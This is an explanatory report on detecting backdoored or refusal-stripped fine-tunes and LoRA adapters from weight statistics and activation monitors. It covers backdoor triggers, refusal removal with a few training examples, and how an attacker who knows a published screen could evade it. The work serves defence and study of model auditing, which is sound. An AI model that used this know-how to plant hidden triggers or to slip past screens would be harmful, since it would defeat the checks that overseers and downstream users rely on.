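# Screening fine-tuned language models against attackers who know the screen

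## What screens of fine-tuned models inspect and what an attacker controls

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model, called the base model, on new data. The resulting model is called a fine-tune. Companies use fine-tuning to fix an output format, teach a house style, or improve a model's answers in a narrow field. The training can also leave harmful behaviour in the fine-tune, by design or by accident, so the people who host or install fine-tunes try to screen them. How much a screen can find depends on the information available, which differs a good deal between two common situations.

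In one of them, a provider trains a model on a customer's data. A company that wants a support assistant with its own tone might upload a file of example prompts and replies. The provider runs the training on its own machines and hosts the result. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes such a service, which requires at least 10 examples. The customer never holds the weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A malicious customer is a data-side attacker, someone who supplies training data while a trusted provider runs the training.

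Researchers differ slightly on how much the customer controls. In the survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) assume that the uploaded data is the only part of training that the customer controls. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) assumes that the customer also sets training parameters such as the learning rate. In both, the provider keeps the base model, the training code and the finished weights.

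OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in steps. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. But such services are not disappearing, and Microsoft (2026) was still announcing additions to its own in April.

In the other situation, a firm downloads a finished model, or a small add-on for one, from a public hub. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the best-known hub, counted more than 2 million public models and 13 million users in 2025. The firm gets a file and whatever description the uploader chose to write. The uploader picked the training data and the training method, and could have edited the weights by hand afterwards. An uploader who means harm is a weight-side attacker, someone who supplies the finished weights. Puertolas Merenciano,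 Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. Their defender has the file but no training data, and does not know what might trigger the bad behaviour.

Model hubs check uploads for malicious software. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page describes a virus scanner that runs on every file at each change, and its *Pickle Scanning* page covers a common file format that can execute hidden code when someone loads it. Harmful behaviour learned in training is stored in the weights as ordinary numbers, so a file could pass both checks and still contain it.

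### The weight change and LoRA

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, which fine-tuning changes. The weight change, written ΔW, is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's. Anyone who has both models can compute ΔW, which means nearly anyone if the base model is public, or the provider if it is proprietary.

If training is free to alter every weight, ΔW has as many numbers in it as the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much smaller form. They guessed that the change a model needs for a new task is simple in a particular mathematical sense (it has low rank), and they forced it to be so by writing it as a product of two thin matrices:

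ΔW = BA

If the original matrix has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The trainer chooses the rank r, which is a small number. Training adjusts only A and B. B starts at zero, so the fine-tune begins as an exact copy of the base model.

For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, the widest dimension Hu and colleagues mention is 12,288. A square matrix of that size holds about 151 million numbers. With r = 4, B and A together hold 98,304, roughly 1,500 times fewer. Hu and colleagues then adapted only two of the matrices in each layer, and the file storing the fine-tune shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions would take about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

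The small file is a LoRA adapter, and people trade adapters freely because they are so small. The file is the weight change, ΔW, so a defender doesn't have to subtract the base model to get it. A user can also merge an adapter into the base model. The result looks like any other full model, but subtracting the base model's weights recovers ΔW. In either case, the defender has several million unlabelled numbers.

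### Backdoors and the loss of refusals

Most research on harmful fine-tunes concerns one of two harms. One is the backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, or trigger. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues give the toy example of an adapter that outputs the word "HACKED" whenever the input contains the token "cf" and otherwise behaves normally. A real attacker would presumably want something more harmful, such as insecure code for one client's projects, but the model would still do its advertised job well on every input the buyer thinks to try.

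A cruder change is the loss of refusals. Fine-tuning can undo the training that providers use to make their models decline harmful requests. In an early experiment summarised by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM used 10 training examples, costing less than $0.20, to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with a wide range of harmful requests, including requests for malware and hate speech. OpenAI shuts that model down on October 23, 2026, but other models had the same weakness.

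Huang and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 2 7B, to refuse harmful questions, then fine-tuned it to judge the sentiment of short texts, mixing in different proportions of harmful examples. The model gave more harmful answers as that proportion rose, but its accuracy on the sentiment task hardly changed, so a customer who tested only that task would not have noticed the damage. They also found that the model fitted its old refusal examples less well, which they describe as forgetting, and fitted harmful answers better, even for questions that were not in the fine-tuning data.

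Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even without an attacker. The survey describes customers who upload harmful text because they never filtered their data, and it cites several studies in which wholly benign data weakened refusals too. The effect varies, though. Harmful answers barely increased when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on sentiment data alone.

A defender can detect lost refusals by asking the fine-tuned model a range of harmful questions. A backdoor is harder to detect because it shows up only if a test input happens to contain the trigger or something close to it, and the attacker could have chosen any text as the trigger.

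### What each kind of screen receives and returns

A data screen checks the training examples, usually before training. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, in a version written for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, describes a service that scores uploaded data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the content exceeds a set severity, the training job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. Customers cannot change the thresholds. The provider has the data this screen needs, but a firm downloading an adapter usually does not. Data screens can also miss harmful training, as researchers have shown in experiments with checks of this type.

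A behavioural audit runs the fine-tuned model on a set of test inputs and judges its outputs. Microsoft also does this after training and before deployment. Its automated system holds a simulated conversation with the model and blocks it if harmful answers exceed an acceptable rate. OpenAI tests across 13 safety categories, each with its own pass mark, and tells the customer which ones the model failed. These audits work well for detecting lost refusals. They are less suited to backdoors because the auditor doesn't know the trigger, and adding test inputs only raises the chance of hitting it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that the computation its own behavioural detector needs grows in proportion to the number of test inputs, and that the detector's success depends on choosing inputs close to the undisclosed trigger.

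A weight screen reads a model's weights without running the model. It takes an adapter, or a precomputed ΔW, and returns a score. The screen that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built is a small example. It uses only the four matrices in one layer that handle attention (the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another). For each matrix, it computes five summary statistics of ΔW, such as its overall size and how far a single direction dominates it. A simple classifier turns the resulting 20 numbers into a score between 0 and 1, and the defender flags any adapter that scores above a threshold. The screen needs no test inputs, so the choice of trigger makes no difference.

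The screen needs examples to learn from, in this case 400 benign adapters and 100 backdoored ones for each family of base models. A firm that gets a score of 0.9 for an adapter can conclude that the adapter's statistics resemble those of the backdoored examples, but not what the adapter does or when it does it.

Some methods that their developers present as audits of weights also run the model. For instance, a method may use ΔW to find suspicious directions, then check whether the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing an input, move along them. Introspection adapters, extra weights that make a fine-tuned model report what it has learned, also require running the model, and researchers dispute how well they hold up against an attacker who knows about them. Activation probes inspect the model's internals, but only while it runs. *Towards Safeguarding LLM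 Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, for example, trains a small classifier on the activations at the last token of each input.

Screens that inspect activations have to run the model, so they are not weight screens in the strict sense. What they find can depend on which inputs they use. If a backdoor is inactive without its trigger, the activations may look ordinary too. A strict weight screen avoids that weakness but gives up a great deal of information.

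### Error rates and base rates

The two basic measures of a screen are its detection rate, the share of malicious fine-tunes it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of benign fine-tunes it flags. Papers often call the detection rate the true positive rate (TPR). Raising the threshold for flagging a model lowers both rates, so neither is very informative without the other.

Someone also has to decide which fine-tunes count as malicious. A model that no longer refuses harmful requests after a customer fine-tuned it on innocent data could be labeled either malicious or benign.

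AUROC summarizes a screen's performance over all possible thresholds in one number. It is the probability that the screen scores a random malicious fine-tune higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. It is useful for comparing methods, but it can hide the failure that matters in practice. Suppose 2% of benign fine-tunes score higher than every malicious one, and the other 98% score lower than every malicious one. The AUROC is 0.98, but any threshold low enough to flag a malicious fine-tune also flags that 2% of the benign ones. At a false positive rate of 1%, the screen therefore detects no malicious fine-tunes.

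Why care about a couple of percent? Because malicious fine-tunes are probably rare. Nobody has a good count of them, but take 10,000 fine-tunes of which 10 are malicious, and a screen with a detection rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 6 of the 10. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 benign ones, about 100. Of roughly 106 alarms, 6 are right, or about 6%. In general, if a fraction p of all fine-tunes is malicious, D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate, then

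share of alarms that are right = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

With p at one in a thousand, F dominates the result, as small changes to the example show.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Malicious fine-tunes caught (of 10) | Benign fine-tunes flagged (of 9,990) | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 6 | about 100 | about 6% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | about 100 | about 9% |
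| 60% | 0.1% | 6 | about 10 | about 38% |
| 60% | 0.01% | 6 | about 1 | about 86% |

Perfect detection would barely improve the original screen, but cutting false positives a hundredfold would give a small team results it could act on. Studies often test on equal numbers of benign and malicious cases, which would make the original screen look very good because about 98% of its alarms would be correct.

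Small test sets make low false positive rates hard to establish. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report no errors on their test adapters, but these included only 50 benign adapters per model family. A screen that wrongly flags almost 6% of benign adapters would still make no errors on a sample of 50 about one time in twenty. At that rate, it would raise about 600 false alarms on the 10,000 fine-tunes above.

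The choice of threshold matters for the same reason. They fall back on the threshold that maximises the detection rate minus the false positive rate when the scores of benign and backdoored adapters overlap. This rule gives a percentage point of either rate equal weight. It would therefore select 90% detection with 10% false positives over the example's 60% and 1%. That change would catch three more malicious fine-tunes and raise about 900 more false alarms.

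### Assuming that the attacker knows the screen

In 1883 the linguist and cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Security engineers still follow this rule. A key is small and easy to replace, but designs leak, and a defender who relies on a secret design may not find out when it does.

The rule is quite relevant to screens, because researchers publish them. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues give the layer, the statistics and the form of the classifier, and they link to their code. A weight-side attacker could run such a screen on a model before uploading it. A data-side attacker is at a disadvantage, because the provider can keep its classifiers and test questions private. Even so, Microsoft names the categories in which a file or a fine-tune failed and does not charge for the failed job.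 Honest customers need that message to fix their data, but it also gives dishonest ones some feedback.

An adaptive attacker is one who knows how the screen works and chooses a fine-tune to evade it. A published detection rate may not apply to such an attacker, because it was measured on the particular malicious fine-tunes in the test. The false positive rate depends on what benign users upload, which the attacker has little influence over. So in the example, the detection rate could fall from 60% towards zero while the number of false alarms stayed at 100.

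It is unclear what could serve as the key. In a behavioural audit, fresh, unpublished test inputs come fairly close. A weight screen has less to hide, since it applies a fixed calculation to numbers that a weight-side attacker chose. The defender could keep the calibration adapters secret, but an attacker can train a similar collection and build a working copy of the screen. A screen that stops only careless attackers may still be worth running, particularly if it needs few resources per adapter. Good results against attackers who made no attempt to hide do not show whether weights alone can support a stronger screen. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who does not adapt, and list robustness against one who does as an open problem.

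## Experiments that classify fine-tunes from weight statistics

Several groups have built weight screens for LoRA adapters, and most report near-perfect separation of backdoored adapters from benign ones. But the screens don't all measure the same thing, and a statistic that works perfectly in one study can be close to useless in another.

### From an adapter to a score

An adapter changes many matrices in the base model, each called a module. The adapter file holds a separate B and A for each module, and a screen first multiplies the two to get that module's ΔW.

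Next it breaks ΔW into simple pieces with a standard tool called the singular value decomposition (SVD):

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each piece picks out one direction in the module's input (v) and adds something along one direction in its output (u). The singular value σ is the strength of the piece. Singular values are never negative and, by convention, are listed from largest to smallest. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 non-zero singular values per module, so a short list summarizes a matrix with millions of entries.

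Most hand-built screens summarise that list with some version of these statistics:

- norm, the overall size of the change: √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)
- concentration, the largest value's share of the squared total: σ₁² / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)
- entropy, how evenly the strength is spread: −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)

Suppose one module has singular values (8, 1, 1) and another has (4, 4, 4).

| Statistic | (8, 1, 1) | (4, 4, 4) |
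|---|---|---|
| Norm | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Largest value's share of the squared total | 64/66 = 97% | 16/48 = 33% |
| Largest value's share of the plain total | 8/10 = 80% | 4/12 = 33% |
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 0.64 | 1.10 |

The two changes are similar in size, but a single direction dominates the first. Entropy is low when concentration is high. It is zero when only one direction contributes and reaches its maximum, log 3 or about 1.10, when all three are equally strong. The table has two versions of concentration because papers define it differently. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues divide by the plain total, so they would record 80% for the first module. A threshold set for one version does not work for the other.

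The usual argument for treating concentration as a sign of a backdoor is that a backdoor is a simple rule, mapping one trigger to one response, and a few strong directions can carry such a rule. On this view, (8, 1, 1) is the suspicious module. But a benign adapter trained on an easy task might look the same, so the screen has to compare each value with what benign adapters normally produce.

The simplest comparison flags any adapter that scores above the highest benign one. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use a more flexible method, which first calculates how many standard deviations each statistic is above or below its average over a set of calibration adapters. If average concentration were 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a value of 97% would become +5.7 and 33% would become −0.7. A logistic regression then multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds them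 up and converts the sum into the adapter's score. It learns the weights from labelled examples of both kinds of adapter, so a statistic that does not help distinguish them gets a weight near zero.

### One weight change, many factorisations

A developer might be tempted to skip the SVD and give B and A directly to a classifier. The trouble is that the same ΔW has infinitely many factorisations. If you double every number in B and halve every number in A, the product stays the same. More generally, for any invertible r × r matrix G,

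(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

The two adapter files may look completely different, yet they produce the same fine-tune. A classifier that reads the raw factors can learn how training split the product into factors, which has no effect on what the model does.

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove this ambiguity before any learning starts. They convert each module's update into a canonical form, meaning one standard representation that all equivalent factorisations share. Computing the full ΔW and then decomposing it would be slow, so they work from the thin matrices:

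1. Write B as Q_B R_B, where the columns of Q_B are perpendicular and of length one, and R_B is a small r × r matrix. This is a QR decomposition. Do the same for the transpose of A, giving Aᵀ = Q_A R_A.
2. Multiply the small matrices to get M = R_B R_Aᵀ. Substituting gives ΔW = Q_B M Q_Aᵀ.
3. Take the SVD of M, which is only r × r.
4. Multiply the resulting directions by Q_B and Q_A to get the directions of ΔW itself.

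Multiplying by Q_B or Q_A does not stretch vectors, so M and ΔW have the same non-zero singular values. At rank 16, M has 256 entries however large the model is. Han and colleagues measured 0.78 milliseconds per update with this shortcut, compared with 73 milliseconds for a direct SVD. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also use the shortcut to compute singular values.

ΔW does not fully determine its singular directions. Reversing the signs of both u and v in one piece leaves the piece unchanged, so the software needs a convention for choosing signs. Equal singular values leave more freedom. With (4, 4, 4), you can rotate the three input directions, rotate the output directions to match, and get the same ΔW, so the order of the directions is arbitrary. With (8, 1, 1), the leading direction is fixed apart from its sign, but you can still rotate the other two. This ambiguity doesn't affect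 norm, concentration or entropy, which depend only on the singular values, but it matters for a classifier that reads directions, as W2T's does. Han and colleagues fix the order and signs with a deterministic rule, which makes results repeatable on the same software, though the choice of tied directions is still arbitrary.

Two different weight changes also have different canonical forms, even if the fine-tunes behave alike. The canonical form does not remove random variation between training runs, and the current method does not cover merged or combined adapters.

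Han and colleagues trained a network on the canonical pieces to predict properties of an adapter, but did not test for backdoors. For image-model adapters each trained on one celebrity's face, the network predicted facial attributes with an average AUROC of about 0.90, while the best method that read raw factors reached 0.61. Without the canonical form, their method's performance fell close to that of the raw-factor methods. Results were weaker for language adapters each trained on a single short text, where the AUROC for predicting the text's emotions was 0.61.

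Han and colleagues also predicted the accuracy of 10,000 adapters trained on a set of science questions, with an average error of about a third of a percentage point. However, the adapters differed in learning rate and number of training passes, which affect both the weights and the accuracy. The network may therefore have predicted accuracy from signs of how heavily each adapter had been trained. That is fine for predicting accuracy, but it would be a serious problem in a backdoor screen, because an uploader's choice of learning rate is not evidence of malice. They caution against treating such tools as definitive judgments about a model's intent or safety.

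### A classifier that reads whole matrices

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) had earlier released the largest collection of adapters for testing weight screens, a benchmark called PADBench with 13,300 benign and backdoored adapters. It covers seven language models, five variants of low-rank fine-tuning and several kinds of trigger. It also includes a few hundred adapters each for an image model and a model that handles both images and text. Most settings contain 250 benign and 250 backdoored adapters.

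The PEFTGuard screen uses the full ΔW for the query and value matrices, two of the four attention matrices, rather than hand-picked statistics. It stacks these from every layer, which for Llama 2 7B makes 64 grids of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers. A convolutional layer, which slides small learned filters across the grids, shrinks the stack, and a few standard network layers then classify the result. Because the input is ΔW, the choice of factorisation makes no difference, and adapters of different ranks give inputs of the same shape.

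Sun and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each setting, using 80% of that setting's adapters for training and validation and the rest for testing. Average accuracy was between 98% and 100% for every trigger type, language model and fine-tuning variant. In one setting, training on only 100 adapters still gave 97% accuracy. An older detector that runs the model on learned queries was 88% accurate on a sentiment task and 51% accurate, about the same as guessing, on adapters trained to follow general instructions.

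It is hard to tell what the classifier learned. Replacing its convolutional layer with one that averages neighbouring numbers reduced accuracy to 50%, so the signal must lie in finer detail than local averages preserve. The transfer tests provide better evidence of what it learned.

Four of the trigger types share a base model and a news-classification task. A classifier trained on one type usually failed on the others. Sun and colleagues got much better results by training on three types at once, adding a training objective that groups adapters of the same class, and averaging the parameters of three classifiers.

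| Trigger type absent from training | Best accuracy after training on one other type | Accuracy after training on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 61% | 93% |
| Rare word | 57% | 90% |
| Particular sentence structure | 54% | 91% |
| Biblical writing style | 95% | 95% |

The low figures in the middle column are partly due to misplaced thresholds. A classifier trained on fixed-sentence triggers reached only 64% accuracy on biblical-style triggers, but its AUROC there was 0.965. It ranked the adapters well but used the wrong threshold. A defender would have no examples of the new attack with which to correct that threshold.

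The right-hand column is the best evidence in this group of studies that a weight screen can detect an attack it was not trained on. The error rates are still high for routine use. If the errors fall evenly on benign and backdoored adapters, accuracy of 90% to 95% means a false positive rate of 5% to 10%, or 500 to 1,000 false alarms in 10,000 benign adapters. All the tests used the same base model and task.

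Classifiers transferred better across ranks, and one trained at rank 256 scored between 96% and 100% at ranks from 8 to 2,048. They mostly can't transfer to a new base model, because matrices of a different size need a new classifier. Sun and colleagues mention shrinking all inputs to a common size, which worked for the models in the training set, but they leave open how well it works on unfamiliar models.

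A classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters had an AUROC of 0.000 on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training. Every backdoored adapter scored below every benign one, so the scores separated the two groups perfectly but in the wrong direction. When Sun and colleagues trained on AdaLoRA adapters directly, accuracy was 100%, even though the backdoors in those adapters worked on only about 11% of triggered inputs. They argue, reasonably, that a weak backdoor can still be dangerous. But because the classifier detected even backdoors that mostly don't work, the result suggests that it responds to traces of the altered training data, whether or not the model has learned the behaviour.

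### Studies that disagree about the useful statistic

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues returned to hand-built statistics in a study that has two versions. The earlier version, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, listed by the ICLR 2026 conference, covers 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for one base model, Llama 3.2 3B. It reports 97% accuracy and a false positive rate under 2%. A screen that flagged nothing would be 80% accurate on these 500 adapters. If both reported figures refer to the full set, the screen made about 15 errors, of which at most 7 were false alarms, so it missed roughly 8 or more of the 100 backdoors.

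The later version adds Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trains a separate detector for each base model. These detectors made no errors on their test adapters, 50 benign and 50 backdoored for each model. The earlier abstract mentions the concentration of the singular values, their entropy and the "distribution shape". The later paper uses five statistics: norm, concentration, entropy, the largest singular value and kurtosis, which measures whether a few entries of ΔW are unusually large compared with the rest.

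None of the five statistics is sufficient on its own. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues scored each one separately on the calibration adapters and averaged the results over the four attention matrices. The norm had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.61, depending on the base model, and the largest singular value did slightly better. Concentration, entropy and kurtosis ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. The best statistic differed by model (concentration for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma). The direction of a difference could also change between models, so they scored each statistic in whichever direction worked better.

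They also interpreted the leading direction in the Llama adapters by finding the words it most promotes. In adapters with the largest share of poisoned examples, a fragment of "HACKED" typically appeared among the top five or so words. In those with the smallest share, it was nearly always missing from the top 20. The classifier also flagged these weakly poisoned adapters in the test set, so it does not depend on a readable payload.

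Travis Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a preprint of May 2026, suggests the opposite. The base model is Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and each adapter changes seven matrices in each of 28 layers, 196 modules in all. These include the attention matrices and those in the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. Lelle computed 19 candidate statistics per adapter and compared 4 clean adapters with 30 backdoored ones. The best statistic was the standard deviation of the norm across modules, after scaling each norm for matrix size, which was higher for every backdoored adapter than for every clean one. The mean norm was nearly as good, while measures of spectral concentration scored between 0.52 and 0.64.

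Norms are thus a perfect classifier in Lelle's study and almost useless in the study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, while the reverse is true of concentration. The variety of benign adapters is a plausible explanation. Lelle's adapters all learned the same task, so their norms hardly differ and a small shift is easy to detect. In the backdoored group, feed-forward matrices grew by 2% to 3% on average, and attention matrices by 0.4% to 1.4%. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues drew benign adapters from eight datasets, and differences between tasks could easily obscure a shift of that size. They also measured only attention matrices, which changed least in Lelle's experiments.

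Lelle's perfect score is more fragile than it sounds. The clean values run from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of 0.0001) and the backdoored ones from 1.062 to 1.119. The paper describes the gap between the groups as large compared with the spread of the clean values, but by these numbers it is about a third of that spread. The threshold is the highest of the four clean values, so none of those four could be a false positive. A fifth clean adapter from the same process would have a one in five chance of exceeding the other four and being flagged, which makes the expected false positive rate 20%.

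The separation itself seems real for this base model and task. There are 46,376 ways to pick 4 adapters out of 34, so a meaningless statistic would very rarely split the groups cleanly by luck, even with 19 attempts. When Lelle repeated the test on two other models, however, the AUROC of each statistic changed considerably.

| Statistic | Qwen 2.5 1.5B (4 clean, 30 backdoored) | Qwen 2.5 7B (4 clean, 19 backdoored) | Llama 3.2 1B (3 clean, 3 backdoored) |
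|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of norms across modules | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Mean norm, all modules | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Mean norm, feed-forward modules | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
| Attention norm divided by feed-forward norm | 0.992 | 0.526 | 0.778 |
| Mean size of B relative to A | 0.867 | 0.658 | 1.000 |

On the larger Qwen model, no statistic scored above 0.70. The best one caught 9 of 19 backdoored adapters at a threshold that flagged none of the four clean ones. Lelle attributes the failure to the random seed, which determines the adapter's starting values and other random parts of training. A backdoor shifted the best statistic by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters on the small model, but by about a quarter of one on the large model. Two clean adapters with different seeds could therefore differ more than a clean adapter and a backdoored one.

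The old threshold also fails on the 7B model, where values are around 0.6 in the same units, so a cut-off of 1.052 would flag nothing. Lelle concludes that a defender has to recalibrate for each base model, and that a single statistic may still not work. Lelle suggests comparing adapters with clean ones trained with several seeds on the same base model, or combining several norms, but does not test either idea.

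The perfect scores on Llama are weak evidence. With six adapters in two groups of three, a meaningless statistic has a one in ten chance of separating the groups perfectly, in one direction or the other, so you would expect about two out of 19 such statistics to do so. Four did, but three of them were closely related averages of the norm. The fourth, the size of B relative to A, is also a poor choice because it depends on the factorisation and so isn't a property of ΔW.

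### What else could explain the scores

In all three backdoor studies, the people who built the screen also made the malicious adapters. This is normal in a young field, but it limits what held-out tests can show. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used two triggers, a rare token and the phrase "Important update:", in both the calibration set and the test set. Their test adapters differ from the calibration adapters in random seed and slice of data, so the experiment measures whether the screen detects more adapters from the same recipe. Sun and colleagues' tests on unseen triggers are stricter, and their scores are lower. A blind test, where someone else makes the models and withholds the labels, would be stricter still.

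The benign adapters are fairly uniform too. Each of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' test sets has 50, drawn from four of the eight datasets used for calibration, so no benign task is new to the screen. For each of two tasks, Sun and colleagues reused the same 250 benign adapters against four attacks. People who upload to a public hub choose their own ranks, learning rates, training lengths and sets of modules, and their data may be in any language. A false positive rate measured on a uniform collection is therefore probably lower than the rate on a public hub would be.

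Differences in training are the hardest confound to rule out. Lelle's design controls for them best, because both groups share a task and training settings. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list the benign adapters in their benchmark by dataset, but the poisoned ones only by trigger and share of poisoned examples. If the poisoned adapters all learned one underlying task, a classifier could do well partly by recognising that task. They also describe rank-16 adapters "applied at layer 21" and refer to "the finetuned layer", which suggests that the adapters change only the layer the screen reads. An ordinary adapter changes many layers, and a backdoor could have its main effect in any of them. In their tests, poisoned and benign adapters were much less clearly separated at layers 3 and 9.

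Developers could add a useful control with fairly little work by training benign adapters on harmless conditional rules, such as answering in French when a message starts with "FR:". Like a backdoor, such a rule pairs a trigger with a special response, but customers have good reasons to want it. The benign sets in these studies consist of ordinary public datasets with no such rules deliberately added. If a screen flagged the French adapters as often as the backdoored ones, it would be detecting narrow rules in general, and someone would still have to run each flagged model to find out whether its rule was harmful.

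## Experiments that turn a weight change into a description of behaviour

Since 2025 several groups have tried to use the weight change, ΔW, to work out what a fine-tune has learned instead of only giving it a score. Some use ΔW to decide what to monitor while the model runs, and others train a model to describe ΔW in words. Nearly all of the more successful methods run the fine-tuned model. Methods that write descriptions can also produce a fluent account of something the fine-tune never learned, a failure that isn't possible with a numerical score.

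### Watching the strongest directions of ΔW

The screens that summarise singular values throw away the directions that go with them. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, keep the directions. If an activation a enters a matrix, the fine-tune's output differs from the base model's by

ΔW a = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

Each term moves the output along one direction u, and the move is large if σ is large and the input a points along v. A new response to a trigger has to come from terms like these in some layer, and the terms with large singular values can change the output most. The top directions are therefore a sensible place to look for new behaviour, though a harmful behaviour won't necessarily use them.

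Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. They chose the last matrix of the attention block and the last of the feed-forward block, because these write directly into the activations that pass from layer to layer. The directions then serve as a monitor on live traffic:

1. Run the fine-tune on ordinary inputs. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity (a measure of alignment from −1 to 1) with the activation at any token.
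2. Compute the same similarities for each new input.
3. Flag the input if any token falls outside the recorded range on any direction, then widen the range to include it.

The defender has to act on the first alarm because a second use of the same trigger may fall inside the widened range.

The false positive rate here is the share of benign inputs, not benign fine-tunes, that the monitor flags. It falls as the monitor sees more inputs. If inputs arrive in random order, the nth input has a 1/n chance of setting a new high on a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low, so with t directions the rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound drops to 1% only after 256,000 inputs. The real rate can be much lower because one odd input may set new highs or lows on several directions at once. It can also jump if the traffic changes, for example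 when customers start writing in a new language.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors that switch off refusals, and on models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge of a topic. For the unlearned models, the monitor had to detect questions about that topic.

| Fine-tunes | Triggered or off-limits inputs flagged | Ordinary inputs flagged |
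|---|---|---|
| LoRA backdoors, five trigger types | 67% to 100% | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Backdoors from training all weights, three trigger types | 93% to 100% | about 0.6% |
| Backdoors planted through preference data | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned: Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.8% |
| Unlearned: hazardous biology and cyber knowledge | 36.2% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned: harmful content in general | 95.4% | 0.9% |

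Eight of the nine backdoor set-ups scored 93% or more. The ninth scored 67%, which Zhong and Raghunathan attribute to trigger words that were already common in the calibration traffic. They got a much better result with other words. Their explanation is plausible, but it implies that the monitor depends on clean calibration traffic. Even at a false positive rate of 0.5%, a million ordinary messages a day would produce 5,000 false alarms.

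The weight directions compared favourably with other detectors. BEAT, which uses only a model's outputs, caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts on the five models with poisoned preference data, at a false positive rate of 2%. The weight directions caught 99% to 100%. BEAT did better in its original evaluation, but that evaluation measured false positives on 100 short prompts, whereas Zhong and Raghunathan's benign traffic included attempts to talk a model out of its rules, which are hard to tell from a planted trigger.

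An experiment on one of those models shows why ΔW helps. Principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a set of activations, separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but failed when it included only 10. A single direction from ΔW separated them cleanly. Computing that direction takes no triggered prompts, although picking it out from the other candidates does. It was only the twelfth strongest direction in its matrix, which is a good reason to watch 20 directions.

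The same directions can help audit a model before release. Zhong and Raghunathan ran three public chat models on a million transcripts, collected the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring transcripts for each direction, and had GPT-5.1 summarise what each set had in common. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 2.3% of the summaries mentioned emoji, compared with 0.2% or less for Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B. In a follow-up test on 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The summaries were therefore enough to identify the heaviest emoji user but gave little information about the other two. No OLMo direction got a political label, although political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the OLMo training data that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled. A backdoor can't show up in such an audit unless one of the transcripts contains its trigger.

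### Asking a fine-tune what changed

A monitor's alarm still needs interpreting. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines this interpretation as a task called weight-difference question answering. Given a base model M, a fine-tune M′ and a question in ordinary language about how they differ, a method has to answer correctly. The definition is useful partly because test cases are easy to make. A researcher chooses the answer, trains a fine-tune that fits it, and checks whether the method recovers it.

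Goel and colleagues' own method uses a second LoRA adapter to make a fine-tune describe itself. They trained this adapter on thousands of fine-tunes of one base model, each paired with a question and the right answer. To audit a new fine-tune of that model, the defender attaches the adapter and asks the question.

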